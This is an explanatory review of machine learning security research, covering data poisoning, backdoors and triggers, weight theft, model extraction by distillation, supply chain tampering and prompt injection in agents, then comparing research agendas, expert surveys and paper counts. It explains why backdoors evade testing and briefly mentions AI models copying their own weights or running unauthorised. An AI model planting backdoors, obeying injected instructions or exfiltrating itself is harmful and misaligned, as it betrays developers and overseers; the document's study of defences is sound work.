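# Research on securing machine learning systems against data poisoning, model copying and supply chain tampering

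## The machine learning pipeline and the ways it can be attacked

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model, the system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Attackers can interfere with the examples, copy the model, or tamper with the outside components that developers build on. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

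Much of the field's shared vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes technical standards. Its latest finished taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Hamin and four co-authors (2026) have since drafted a successor, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments due by December 18, 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and calls the systems "SI", for super intelligence. The 2025 definitions remain the settled ones until NIST finishes the new edition.

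### From web pages to a working agent

A hypothetical company building a language model called Wren needs an enormous amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiently training a model with 520 billion weights may take 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody at the company could read that much, so Wren's makers copy public web pages in bulk and download datasets compiled by others. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content is stored on other people's servers. The owner of a listed page, or someone who buys its domain, can change the content before the company collects it.

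*Data poisoning* is changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The motive could be commercial, such as getting a model to recommend one firm's products, or criminal, such as getting a coding assistant to suggest insecure code. The attacker could be an outsider or one of the people who label and clean the data.

The next stage is *pretraining*, the first long training run on general text. Engineers, the cloud provider and the maintainers of borrowed software packages can all affect the training code or the machines it runs on, so any of them could try to plant a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular feature, the *trigger*, is present in its input. NIST calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and "trojan" is a common word for the malicious change itself. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, and so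 can direct changes to the weights or the training process, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately as model poisoning. If Wren's makers save money by starting from another company's pretrained model, that company could also plant a backdoor.

*Post-training* covers the stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. People write examples of good answers, and Wren learns to imitate them. Other people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and Wren is then trained to score well with that second model. These datasets are much smaller than the web crawl, so each contributor supplies a larger share. A dishonest contributor could try to make Wren less likely to refuse dangerous requests, perhaps only when a trigger appears.

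Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, divide a model's life into 32 stages, starting a new one wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change. For example, they separate example-writing from preference-ranking because different people are involved. They criticize the NIST taxonomy for treating everything before deployment as a single training phase. This is a little harsh, since the taxonomy describes pretraining and fine-tuning separately, but its attack categories rarely depend on the difference.

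After training, Wren is a set of files in storage. *Weight theft* means taking those files. An outside hacker, an employee or someone who works for the cloud provider could do it. The thief can then run the model without paying to train it and without the company's usage rules or monitoring. An intruder who can also write to the storage could replace the model with an altered one. Developers can guard against this with a digital signature, which lets a recipient check that a file is the one the developer signed, but a model that was poisoned during training and then signed will still pass the check.

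The company can now publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an interface that accepts queries and returns answers. Publishing the weights makes stealing them pointless, but a hospital that installs Wren then depends on the website that hosts the files, the developers of the packages needed to run them and the channels that deliver updates, as well as on the company. Together with datasets, hardware and outside services, these form the hospital's machine learning supply chain. *Supply chain tampering* is the malicious alteration of any part of that chain.

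Customers who buy access to Wren can try to copy it. *Model extraction* is copying a model's abilities, or parts of its weights, by querying it, without access to the stored files. Some definitions are broader than others. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, which includes making a copy that only behaves like the original. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues mentions only details of a model's architecture and weights. The difference matters for language models because of *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A rival who does it to Wren without permission is committing extraction, and may gain much of Wren's ability without learning any of its weights.

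Finally, a customer uses Wren as an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it selects and feeds the results back to it. A backdoor that would make a chatbot print harmful text can make an agent run harmful commands or send out private files. The agent also reads emails and web pages, and their authors may hide instructions in them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Unlike poisoning, it does not change the weights, though one person might attempt both.

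The pipeline can also loop back from release to training. If the company collects users' conversations and ratings to train the next Wren, hostile users contribute to its training data. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involved systems that kept learning after release.

### Secrecy and integrity

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they break. Attacks on integrity, such as poisoning and backdoors, make a system do something other than its intended job. Attacks on confidentiality, which include extraction, unauthorised distillation and weight theft, let someone obtain information they have no right to.

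NIST calls the secrecy group "privacy compromise", which can mislead a newcomer because it covers leaks of the model itself as well as leaks of personal records from the training data. Researchers in this field have tended to use "privacy" for both. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise the goals of availability breakdown (stopping other people from using the system) and misuse enablement (getting round the owner's restrictions on what a model will produce).

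Supply chain tampering fits this scheme badly. The NIST index lists it beside the goals, but it is a way to achieve them. A doctored software package, for example, could plant a backdoor or send the weights to a stranger. Weight theft barely fits at all. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host models to ordinary cybersecurity, and their glossary has no entry for weight theft or distillation. That scope is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks that exploit learning from data, but a research agenda with the same scope would omit stealing the model's files, which is the most complete way to copy it.

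The remedies also differ. A company that finds poisoned data can remove it and retrain the model, at great expense, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. Secrecy failures can also lead to integrity failures, since someone who holds the weights can study them at leisure for weaknesses to exploit in the original. Vassilev and colleagues note for this reason that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, and Wang and Luan organise their survey around such links between data and models.

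### What a code review would miss

A reviewer can trace an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing check on the length of an input, to particular lines of code, and a patch can fix them. In a poisoned model, the training program may be correct while the bad behaviour lies in the weights, which nobody wrote and no reviewer can yet read as they would a program. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights for planted flaws in the way they often can audit open-source code.

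Testing offers limited protection. Poisoning that aims to ruin a model usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy, but someone planting a backdoor wants the model to do well on every normal test. Vassilev and colleagues write in their definition of a trojan that the trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to be effective. If a trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary inputs and testers try 100,000 inputs, the chance that they encounter it is about 1 in 10,000, so a perfect test score is almost no evidence that the model is clean.

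Poisoning is also harder to repair than an ordinary software bug. A developer who suspects it can search for the responsible examples among trillions of tokens, retrain on data they trust more, or train the model further and hope that the behaviour disappears. The packages, servers and file formats around a model still have ordinary bugs, and the usual scanners and patches work on them.

### Threat models

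No one can say whether Wren is secure without specifying the attacker. A *threat model* describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Batzolis and colleagues divide attackers into outsiders, insiders, intermediaries in the supply chain, and end users. The table gives threat models for an imaginary outsider and an imaginary insider.

| | Outsider who can only publish web pages | Employee with access to training data |
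|---|---|---|
| Wants | Wren to repeat a false claim about a competitor | A backdoor in Wren that an outside paymaster can use later |
| Knows | That developers collect public pages, but little about the filters or the training method | The datasets, the filters and perhaps the planned tests |
| Can reach | Their own pages, before the company collects them | Stored data after filtering, possibly including post-training data |
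| Cannot reach | Post-training data, training code, weights | Training code and weights, if the company separates duties well |
| Can afford | Cheap hosting and many attempts, with a long wait to see any effect | Few attempts, since access logs may identify them |

NIST has terms for the levels of knowledge in the "knows" row. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. The outsider is close to a black-box attacker, and the employee is a gray-box attacker. Researchers deliberately use white-box assumptions to test a defence against the worst case, even though these assumptions may seem unrealistic.

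Tampering by outsiders and tampering by employees call for different protection. Vassilev and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that dataset publishers release a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the item changes, so that developers can check what they download. This check catches pages altered after the publisher compiled the dataset, but it can't detect pages that were hostile from the start or changes an employee makes after the check. To guard against the employee, the company needs access controls, a second person's approval for changes, and *provenance*, a checkable record of where data came from and what anyone did to it. The employee must not be able to edit that record.

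Backdoors also require the attacker to have influence both during training, to plant the behaviour, and during use, to get the trigger into the model's input. Delivering the trigger is a serious obstacle for an attacker who can only publish web pages if Wren is a chatbot that sees only what its users type, but a smaller one if Wren browses the web.

Threat models also have to account for an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and changes tactics in response. The employee in the table may well be one, having attended the meetings where the company chose its filters. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is a weak test, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

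### Ranking the research questions

There are far more open questions in this field than people to work on them. Research funders often rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good a solution would do. Tractability is how far additional work would advance one. Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives already. One way to combine the three is as a product in which the middle terms cancel:

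value per extra researcher = (value ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra researcher)

The last factor is neglectedness. One more person adds 5 per cent to a field of 20 but only 0.05 per cent to a field of 2,000, so if the other two factors are equal, a newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. The other factors are seldom equal, though. For example, a field may be small because sensible people have given up on it.

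How much a machine learning security problem matters depends heavily on the threat model. A backdoor matters more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a toy chatbot, and more if a plausible attacker could plant it. Tractability is hard to judge because the widely used learning algorithms come without proofs of security, so apparent progress may not last. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, which leaves those defences open to the next attack.

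Neglectedness can be measured by counting papers or people, but the count depends on where one draws the boundary of the topic. Vassilev and colleagues put the literature on adversarial machine learning at more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024, but a particular question within the field, such as how to detect tampering with training code, may still have very few. Some writers call a problem neglected when few people work on it, and others when few do relative to its importance, which makes importance part of the measure of neglectedness. A claim that a question is neglected therefore means little unless its author says what they counted and what they compared it with.

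## What published research agendas ask for

A research agenda records what a group of people think others should work on. It is evidence of expert judgement, so its value depends on who the experts were, how the organisers collected their views and what the organisers stood to gain.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that early researchers mostly studied defences against data poisoning and inputs that fool classifiers, and assumed that a model did one limited job, such as detecting fraud, inside a larger system. As general-purpose language models spread after 2020, "AI security" came to include the theft of weights, AI-assisted hacking and the containment of agents. Recent agendas reflect that change and give poisoning less space than a newcomer might expect.

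### Two rankings from Irregular and RAND

*AI Security Priorities* is the most detailed current agenda. Its main sponsors are Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers, and RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation. They invited 30 experts to preliminary interviews and spoke to five, which gave them a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society then added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work. The organisers drew two top-ten lists from the final pool of 68 projects, merging a few similar entries.

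| Rank | Most important (score) | Most cost-effective (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI (46.89) | Public hub of AI security resources (2.29) |
| 2 | Sharing threat information and incident reports (46.75) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired attackers test a company's defences (1.27) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Incident response playbooks (1.00) |
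| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Risk management framework for agents (0.84) |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Threat models of an AI attacking the systems that host it (0.65) |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships (38.50) | Sharing threat information and incident reports (0.59) |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems (36.83) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for weights (35.54) | Analysis of how AI hacking abilities could affect society (0.53) |
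| 9 | Formal verification, or mathematical proof, of security properties (35.20) | Standard terminology (0.51) |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents (33.14) | Government background checks for AI staff (0.48) |

The importance scores are averages of the experts' rescaled ratings. To match the wording of the scoring guide, Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A rating of 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a rating of 4.

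This makes the order fragile. The published average and spread for the deterrence strategy fit nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. That gives (4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 0) ÷ 9 = 46.89. The figures for confidential computing fit four 5s and seven 4s, which gives 42.73. On the original scale, confidential computing would rank above deterrence, at about 4.4 against 4.0. If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, it would have dropped from first to sixth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. The list is decent evidence that these ten projects appealed to the panel, but very weak evidence about their order.

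Cost-effectiveness comes from a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term measures how neglected a project is. The researchers counted public efforts from roughly the past five years that were aimed at the project and large enough to make substantial progress on it. Dividing by that number plus one assumes that every team, including the new one, contributes equally. A project with nine existing teams gets a tenth of the score it would get with none. A large laboratory counts the same as a small team, and confidential work in companies and governments is left out, as Gekker and colleagues admit.

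The second list's ranking seems to depend mainly on how much effort each project would take, so it would be a mistake to read it as a list of neglected problems. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 4 for the resource hub and around 2,000 for confidential computing. Importance varies only about fivefold across the 20 projects with published scores, so the denominator largely determines the ranking. Gekker and colleagues say that the counts of existing work had the least influence of the three factors, which leaves effort as the main driver. The score tables don't show effort and existing work separately, so a reader can't tell how much of confidential computing's poor score is due to its difficulty and how much is due to cloud companies already building it.

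The two lists differ sharply. The resource hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness but has the lowest importance score of all 20 published projects. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) attributes this pattern to the cheap projects being shared tools and practices, while many of the most important ones need governments or deep technical research. Gekker and colleagues estimate, for example, that an AI company could defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, but would need at least five years and government help to withstand a state with a billion-dollar budget. *Expert Survey* (2025) found a similar split, with eight research areas rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years.

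Information sharing and the risk framework for agents appear in both the importance and cost-effectiveness columns. Audits should too, because they had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score (1.74), but the organisers listed them only under importance, which freed a place for background checks.

### Where poisoning and copying appear

None of the 18 distinct priority areas in the two lists is devoted to data poisoning, model extraction or the supply chain, but all three come up within other areas. On audits, Gekker and colleagues write that poisoning and distillation do not fit existing audit procedures, and that many attacks specific to AI still lack reliable tools. Under standards, they want developers to be able to prove the integrity of data and weights throughout training without noticeably slowing it. Under incident response, they want tools to investigate tampering with training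 data, and procedures for returning to an earlier copy of the model known to be safe. Returning to a safe copy requires a company to know which copies are safe, and no priority area is devoted to determining that.

This is hard to interpret because the paper gives scores for only 20 of the 68 projects. The panel may have considered a project on poisoning and rated it poorly, or nobody may have proposed one. Experts may also have felt that the subject already had enough attention, given the size of the existing literature.

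Protecting model weights gets far more space. Confidential computing runs a model inside an isolated part of a processor, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read the weights. The hardware module would go further by storing the weights in a sealed device that does all the model's computation and has only a minimal interface. Red-teaming, background checks and the deterrence strategy are also partly about theft.

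The sealed module cannot by itself prevent distillation, because customers must still receive answers. Gekker and colleagues therefore want an interface that limits how much each answer reveals about the model. They note that decades of cryptographic research support the small hardware modules that protect secret keys, but that no comparable body of work exists for the answers of AI models. How to design such an interface is the agenda's clearest question about extraction, and it is a substantial theoretical problem. The top-ten lists do not mention it because it is part of a hardware project ranked eighth.

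### Three other agendas

Singapore's government convenes an annual meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to this year's report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The writers began with an international scientific report and other lists of priorities, then revised their draft through several rounds of comments. They aimed to state points of broad agreement. They did not score projects, and they left out policy research.

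On training data, Casper and Mindermann focus mainly on what a model should not learn. They want better filters for harmful material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, and suggest that competing developers share these filters. They also want better ways to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. That could help a developer who suspects poisoning, although they present it as a way to understand and prevent harmful behaviour in general. Progress may be slow because experiments on pretraining data are expensive and take a long time.

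Gekker and colleagues mostly want to stop someone from taking a model's weights, whereas Casper and Mindermann, in the Singapore report, give prominence to models whose weights anyone can already download. They put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Such models need safeguards that survive when a user retrains them, and Casper and Mindermann describe careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Their report also covers a conflict in testing between outside evaluators, who need deep access to a model, and its developer, who wants to protect its intellectual property. Ideally, the evaluator could not read the weights and the developer could not see the exact tests. Casper and Mindermann say that secure methods of this kind are known to be possible, but that researchers still need to decide how much access each test requires and build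 the systems.

The agent roadmap, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), came a year earlier. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, gathered industrial and academic researchers together with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the roadmap presents the results. It divides the subject into protecting agents from attackers, protecting what users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents. It also labels each proposed action as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need, which helps readers choose a project.

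Nichols and colleagues' main supply chain proposal is a bill of materials for agents, a structured list of an agent's components and where they came from. It depends on a second proposal, a way to assign version numbers to an agent's model, memory, training data and training process. Ordinary software has version numbers, but an agent is a changing collection of parts that does not always behave the same way twice. They class both proposals as engineering, which seems right. A bill of materials would help a company find every agent that used a dataset known to be poisoned, but it would not help anyone detect the poisoning.

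The National Academies' issue paper *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* was still in progress in August 2026. It will draw partly on discussions at a two-day meeting in April, which the US National Science Foundation requested to help shape future research programmes. The meeting's programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists sessions on defining AI security, threat modelling, agents, evaluation and adapting older security methods. The last session asked participants to identify priorities. None of the session descriptions mentions poisoning, extraction or weights, though the programme shows only which topics the organisers thought deserved a session.

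| Subject | Gekker and colleagues | Casper and Mindermann | Nichols and colleagues | National Academies meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Prove integrity during training; investigate tampering | Filter harmful content; trace behaviour to examples | Version records for data and training process | Threat modelling in general |
| Copying and weights | Isolated hardware; limits on what answers reveal | Safeguards that survive retraining; outside tests that protect intellectual property | Confidentiality of what users entrust to agents | Threat modelling in general |
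| Supply chain | Audit tools that detect supply chain problems | Trace the origin of harmful models | Bill of materials for agents | Secure development practices |
| Agents | Permissions that people can set and audit | Least necessary access; defences against prompt injection | Flexible authorisation; recovery after an attack | Identity, access control, containment |
| Testing | Red-teaming matched to the attacker's strength; audits | Secure access for outside evaluators | Standard test environment | Metrics, benchmarks, red-teaming |

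The four groups agree most in the bottom two rows, where they all want better control over what agents may do and better ways to test whether a system is secure. Participants in the 2025 workshop repeatedly complained that they could not compare results without a standard test environment. In the top three rows, the groups often use similar words to mean different things. For example, a filter for weapons instructions and a check for tampering both concern training data, but the filter would probably miss a backdoor made of harmless-looking text.

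Some requests come from only one group. Only Gekker and colleagues, whose remit included policy, ask for deterrence and government background checks. Safeguards for downloadable models are a headline priority in Singapore but are not among the 18 areas of the Irregular and RAND agenda.

### Who chose the questions

The four agendas are not independent, because some people worked on more than one. Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks and Sella Nevo of RAND co-wrote both the 2025 roadmap and the 2026 rankings. Dawn Song, a computer scientist, advised on the roadmap and sits on the Singapore steering committee. When better agent permissions appear on two lists, some of that agreement may come from the same people repeating their views.

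Financial conflicts of interest are a more obvious worry. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, and that adopting several of the recommendations could expand its market. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. In total, the disclosures list at least seven of the 18 priority areas as close to an author's business. Such overlap may be common in this field. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* describes a path in which an organisation like RAND proposes a solution, a company like Irregular develops it, and others perhaps buy it.

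As a safeguard, RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted parties. Another safeguard was that the workshop participants, not the authors, rated importance, and their first choice was a government strategy that no company could sell. Any bias is more likely to lie in the earlier steps. The organisers compiled the first list of projects, and experts could not rate a project that nobody had put on the list. The organisers also recruited the panel largely through professional networks.

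Consensus can also exclude unusual ideas, though the Irregular and RAND scale gives them some protection. A project that two people rated 5 and ten people rated 2 would average 16.7, and would beat a project that all twelve rated 4. But tenth place on the importance list required a score of about 33, so in practice an unusual question about poisoning would have needed top marks from roughly a third of the scorers, not just two.

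Such ideas are probably less likely to be included in the Singapore process, because it is meant to produce statements that people from rival companies and countries will all accept. Casper and Mindermann say that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. Unauthorised distillation and weight theft fall within those areas, and some participants may be colleagues of the people suspected of them.

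## Surveys, paper counts and staff counts as measures of neglect

Committees can decide which questions deserve more work, but researchers have also polled specialists individually, counted papers, and estimated how many people work on each problem. These methods depend less on one group's discussion, but they measure different things, so a subject can appear to get a lot of attention by one measure and very little by another.

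### A survey of 53 specialists

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Expert Survey* in May 2025. The institute divided AI reliability and security into 105 areas under 20 headings. It invited 515 people, mostly researchers whose papers it had chosen as examples of work in each area, and 53 of them rated at least one area.

The organisers did not assign areas to anyone. Respondents picked the headings that matched their expertise, saw the areas under those headings and skipped any they didn't know well. They rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million or so over two years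 would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers then multiplied the averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

Research on forecasting which abilities appear as models grow scored highest, with 21.25 out of a possible 25. The organisers dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76.

This formula has no term for neglectedness, so an area could rank first even if a thousand people already worked on it. The organisers describe tests for dangerous AI abilities as short of money, but there is little direct evidence for this. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that a lack of funding for talented people was the main obstacle.

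These are the scores for the areas closest to poisoning, copying and the supply chain:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 | 31 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 | 36 |
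| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 | 41 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 | 52 |
| Model robustness and oracle protection, which includes extraction by query | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 | 73 |

The summary of *Expert Survey* reports eight areas as highly important but not tractable, while its results list nine. Six of the nine are security problems: access control, supply chain integrity, weight security, confidential computing, detecting modified models or poisoned data, and stopping a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. The other three concern understanding or supervising models.

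A rating of 3 means neutral, and only access control and self-copying averaged below 3, so "not tractable" is too strong a description of most of these ratings. On average, the raters of supply chain integrity were undecided about whether $10 million would help, and the raters of confidential computing leaned towards yes. The organisers recommend larger programmes lasting several years for the hard security areas, which may be right, but they did not ask the respondents what a larger sum would achieve.

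The samples are also small, with only four raters for most areas in the table. Data centre security had seven, who gave it an average importance of 4.14 with a variance of 2.14. If those seven were a random sample of specialists, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would run from about 2.8 to the top of the scale. The published figures are consistent with five or six high ratings and one or two low ones, so a single sceptic may have lowered the area's rank by several places.

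Comparisons between areas are even less reliable, because different people rated different headings. The two areas on poisoning came under separate headings, so we can't tell from their scores whether specialists think detecting poisoned data is harder than defending against it. Extraction by query has a different problem, because the description respondents read combined it with filtering hostile inputs and adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Someone who thought adversarial training was a dead end might have given the whole area a lower score, so its rank of 73 is poor evidence that specialists consider extraction unimportant.

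People who choose which areas to rate may also favour their own subject. The organisers couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous. They reasonably advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

### Attack papers and defence papers

Counting papers avoids relying on opinions about neglect, though someone still has to decide what each paper is about. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, started with 16 reviews known in security research as "systematisations of knowledge" and hand-labelled the works they cited. A paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was to find, improve or test a way of exploiting a weakness. It counted as a defence if it mainly helped to prevent, detect or limit such attacks. Zhang left out surveys, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution. After removing duplicates,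 Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

That ratio depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. With duplicates included, the 16 bibliographies contain 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. One review, about mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer, supplies 162 of the defences, and the ratio rises to 1.92 without it. Another, about how to evaluate attacks by people who cannot see inside a model, supplies 172 attacks and only 5 defences, and removing only that review lowers the ratio to 1.10. The size of the imbalance is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly secure, because 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences.

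Some of the imbalance comes from the reviews' topics. A review of an attack cites attacks, and Zhang notes that the defence-heavy reviews are mostly about particular defences. The labels can also be debatable. Zhang counts tools for defeating facial recognition as attacks because they make a recognition system fail, but someone using one to avoid surveillance would probably call it a defence.

The split by publication venue is more informative. Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. All four leading security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 3.50, while NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, published slightly more defence papers. Computer vision conferences were an exception among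 the AI venues, and one of them published 17 attack papers for every defence paper.

Zhang takes this as a sign that security reviewers reward attacks. Another possible explanation is that many defences change how a model is trained, so the people who develop them may think of themselves as machine learning researchers and send their papers to machine learning conferences.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them from the same four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 24 were about defences, so attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.7 to 1. Since this count doesn't depend on what reviewers chose to cite, it is decent evidence that the lean towards attacks at security conferences is real.

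In a second set of surveys, Zhang also found a mean ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across the 15 where a ratio could be computed, with individual ratios from 0.31 to 5.13. Averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. For example, two surveys with ratios of 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 are balanced overall, but their ratios average 1.25. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, or 1.68 to 1.

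### Why defences might lag

Zhang gives several reasons for the gap, most of them about incentives. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers without making the system much slower or less accurate. Every new model also gives researchers something else to attack. A defence may lose its value as soon as somebody breaks it, whereas the discovery of a weakness can remain prestigious after the exploit is obsolete. Defences can also interfere with each other, so protecting a model against one threat can expose it to another.

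Attacks can also be cheaper to study than defences. Some researchers have copied neural networks by measuring physical signals from the hardware that runs them. A university laboratory can demonstrate this with equipment anyone can buy, but preventing it may require redesigned chips. Companies are better placed to do that work but have little reason to publish it. A 2024 review of model extraction from phones and other devices reported no known industry defences against several of the threats it covered. There may have been none, or companies may have kept them secret, in which case the published literature overstates the gap.

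One objection to Zhang's argument is that attacks should come first, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Attack research also sometimes reassures defenders. A review of attempts to reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants share in joint training found some of the threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested. Zhang replies that researchers have studied several kinds of attack, including model extraction, for years. The imbalance opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, whereas it should have shrunk as the field matured if the field's youth were the cause.

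This reply is weaker than it looks, because the systems changed during the same period. A defender who knows how to attack an image classifier has learned only a limited amount about attacks on a language model, and less about attacks on an agent with access to someone's email. Researchers therefore have to repeat some of their exploration after each change. Zhang accepts that some subfields may still need more attacks than defences, and doesn't claim that the numbers should be equal.

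A better objection is that defences exist but nobody uses them. They may slow a product down, cost too much or need changes to hardware and working practices. In that case, more defence papers would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on engineers who can make existing ideas work. Zhang largely accepts this and broadens the recommendation to include deployment, maintenance and secure hardware, but argues that private fixes don't give the field a shared understanding of what works. The paper leaves open which incentives would change researchers' behaviour.

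Even a perfect count of this kind would not show which question is neglected, because researchers could publish far too few defences overall while more than enough people worked on backdoor detection. None of the 16 reviews is devoted to poisoning, backdoors or the supply chain. Two are about copying models. The one on physical signals covers 70 attacks and 16 defences, and the one on phones and other devices covers 30 attacks and 26 defences. A survey of model stealing adds 76 attacks and 36 defences. So there is some evidence that defences against copying lag behind attacks, and almost no evidence either way about poisoning.

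The count also misses recent papers, which is hard to fix because reviews take time to write and publish. Zhang warns that this delay probably explains the apparent narrowing of the gap after 2022. Most attacks on agents are too new to appear. Counting papers also treats a weekend's experiment the same as a three-year engineering project, which probably understates the effort that goes into defences.

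### Counting people

Staff counts are the measure that best fits the definition of neglectedness used earlier, in which one more person matters more in a small field. Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on five problems. The problems are protecting the confidentiality and integrity of models, controlling who may use them for what, verifying what large computing facilities are doing, working safely with AI that might be untrustworthy, and catching AI systems that run without authorisation. Many of these people also do other work, so Chaver puts the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60.

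Chaver listed organisations and estimated the number of contributors at each. The published ranges for the five problems add up to 88 to 150 people, with a midpoint of 119, which is presumably the source of the 120 figure. About 30 to 40 of them work on measures such as high security standards for AI companies. Another 30 to 50 work on filtering training data, recording its provenance and analysing how someone might sabotage a model during development. Only 1 to 5 work on the problem of unauthorised AI systems. By this count, protecting training data is one of the better-staffed of the five problems, though all five have few people working on them.

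For comparison, Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure against AI-assisted hacking. Chaver describes red-teaming of AI systems and tests of their hacking abilities as relatively well supplied with money, talent and attention, and doesn't recommend them as top priorities. By contrast, the Irregular and RAND agenda ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Both could be right if there is plenty of red-teaming but little that would stop a capable government.

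The estimate of 120 covers people working on these problems with extreme risks in mind, and Chaver set aside work that relies heavily on machine learning research. It therefore excludes someone who secures a cloud company's data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, even though that person may do more to protect model weights than several of the people counted. It also generally excludes academics who develop backdoor detectors. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and warns that it probably missed independent and confidential work.

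These choices greatly affect the conclusion. If cloud companies employ another 450 people full-time whose work is just as useful, the field is about ten times as large as Chaver's estimate. Nobody has published a count of those people.

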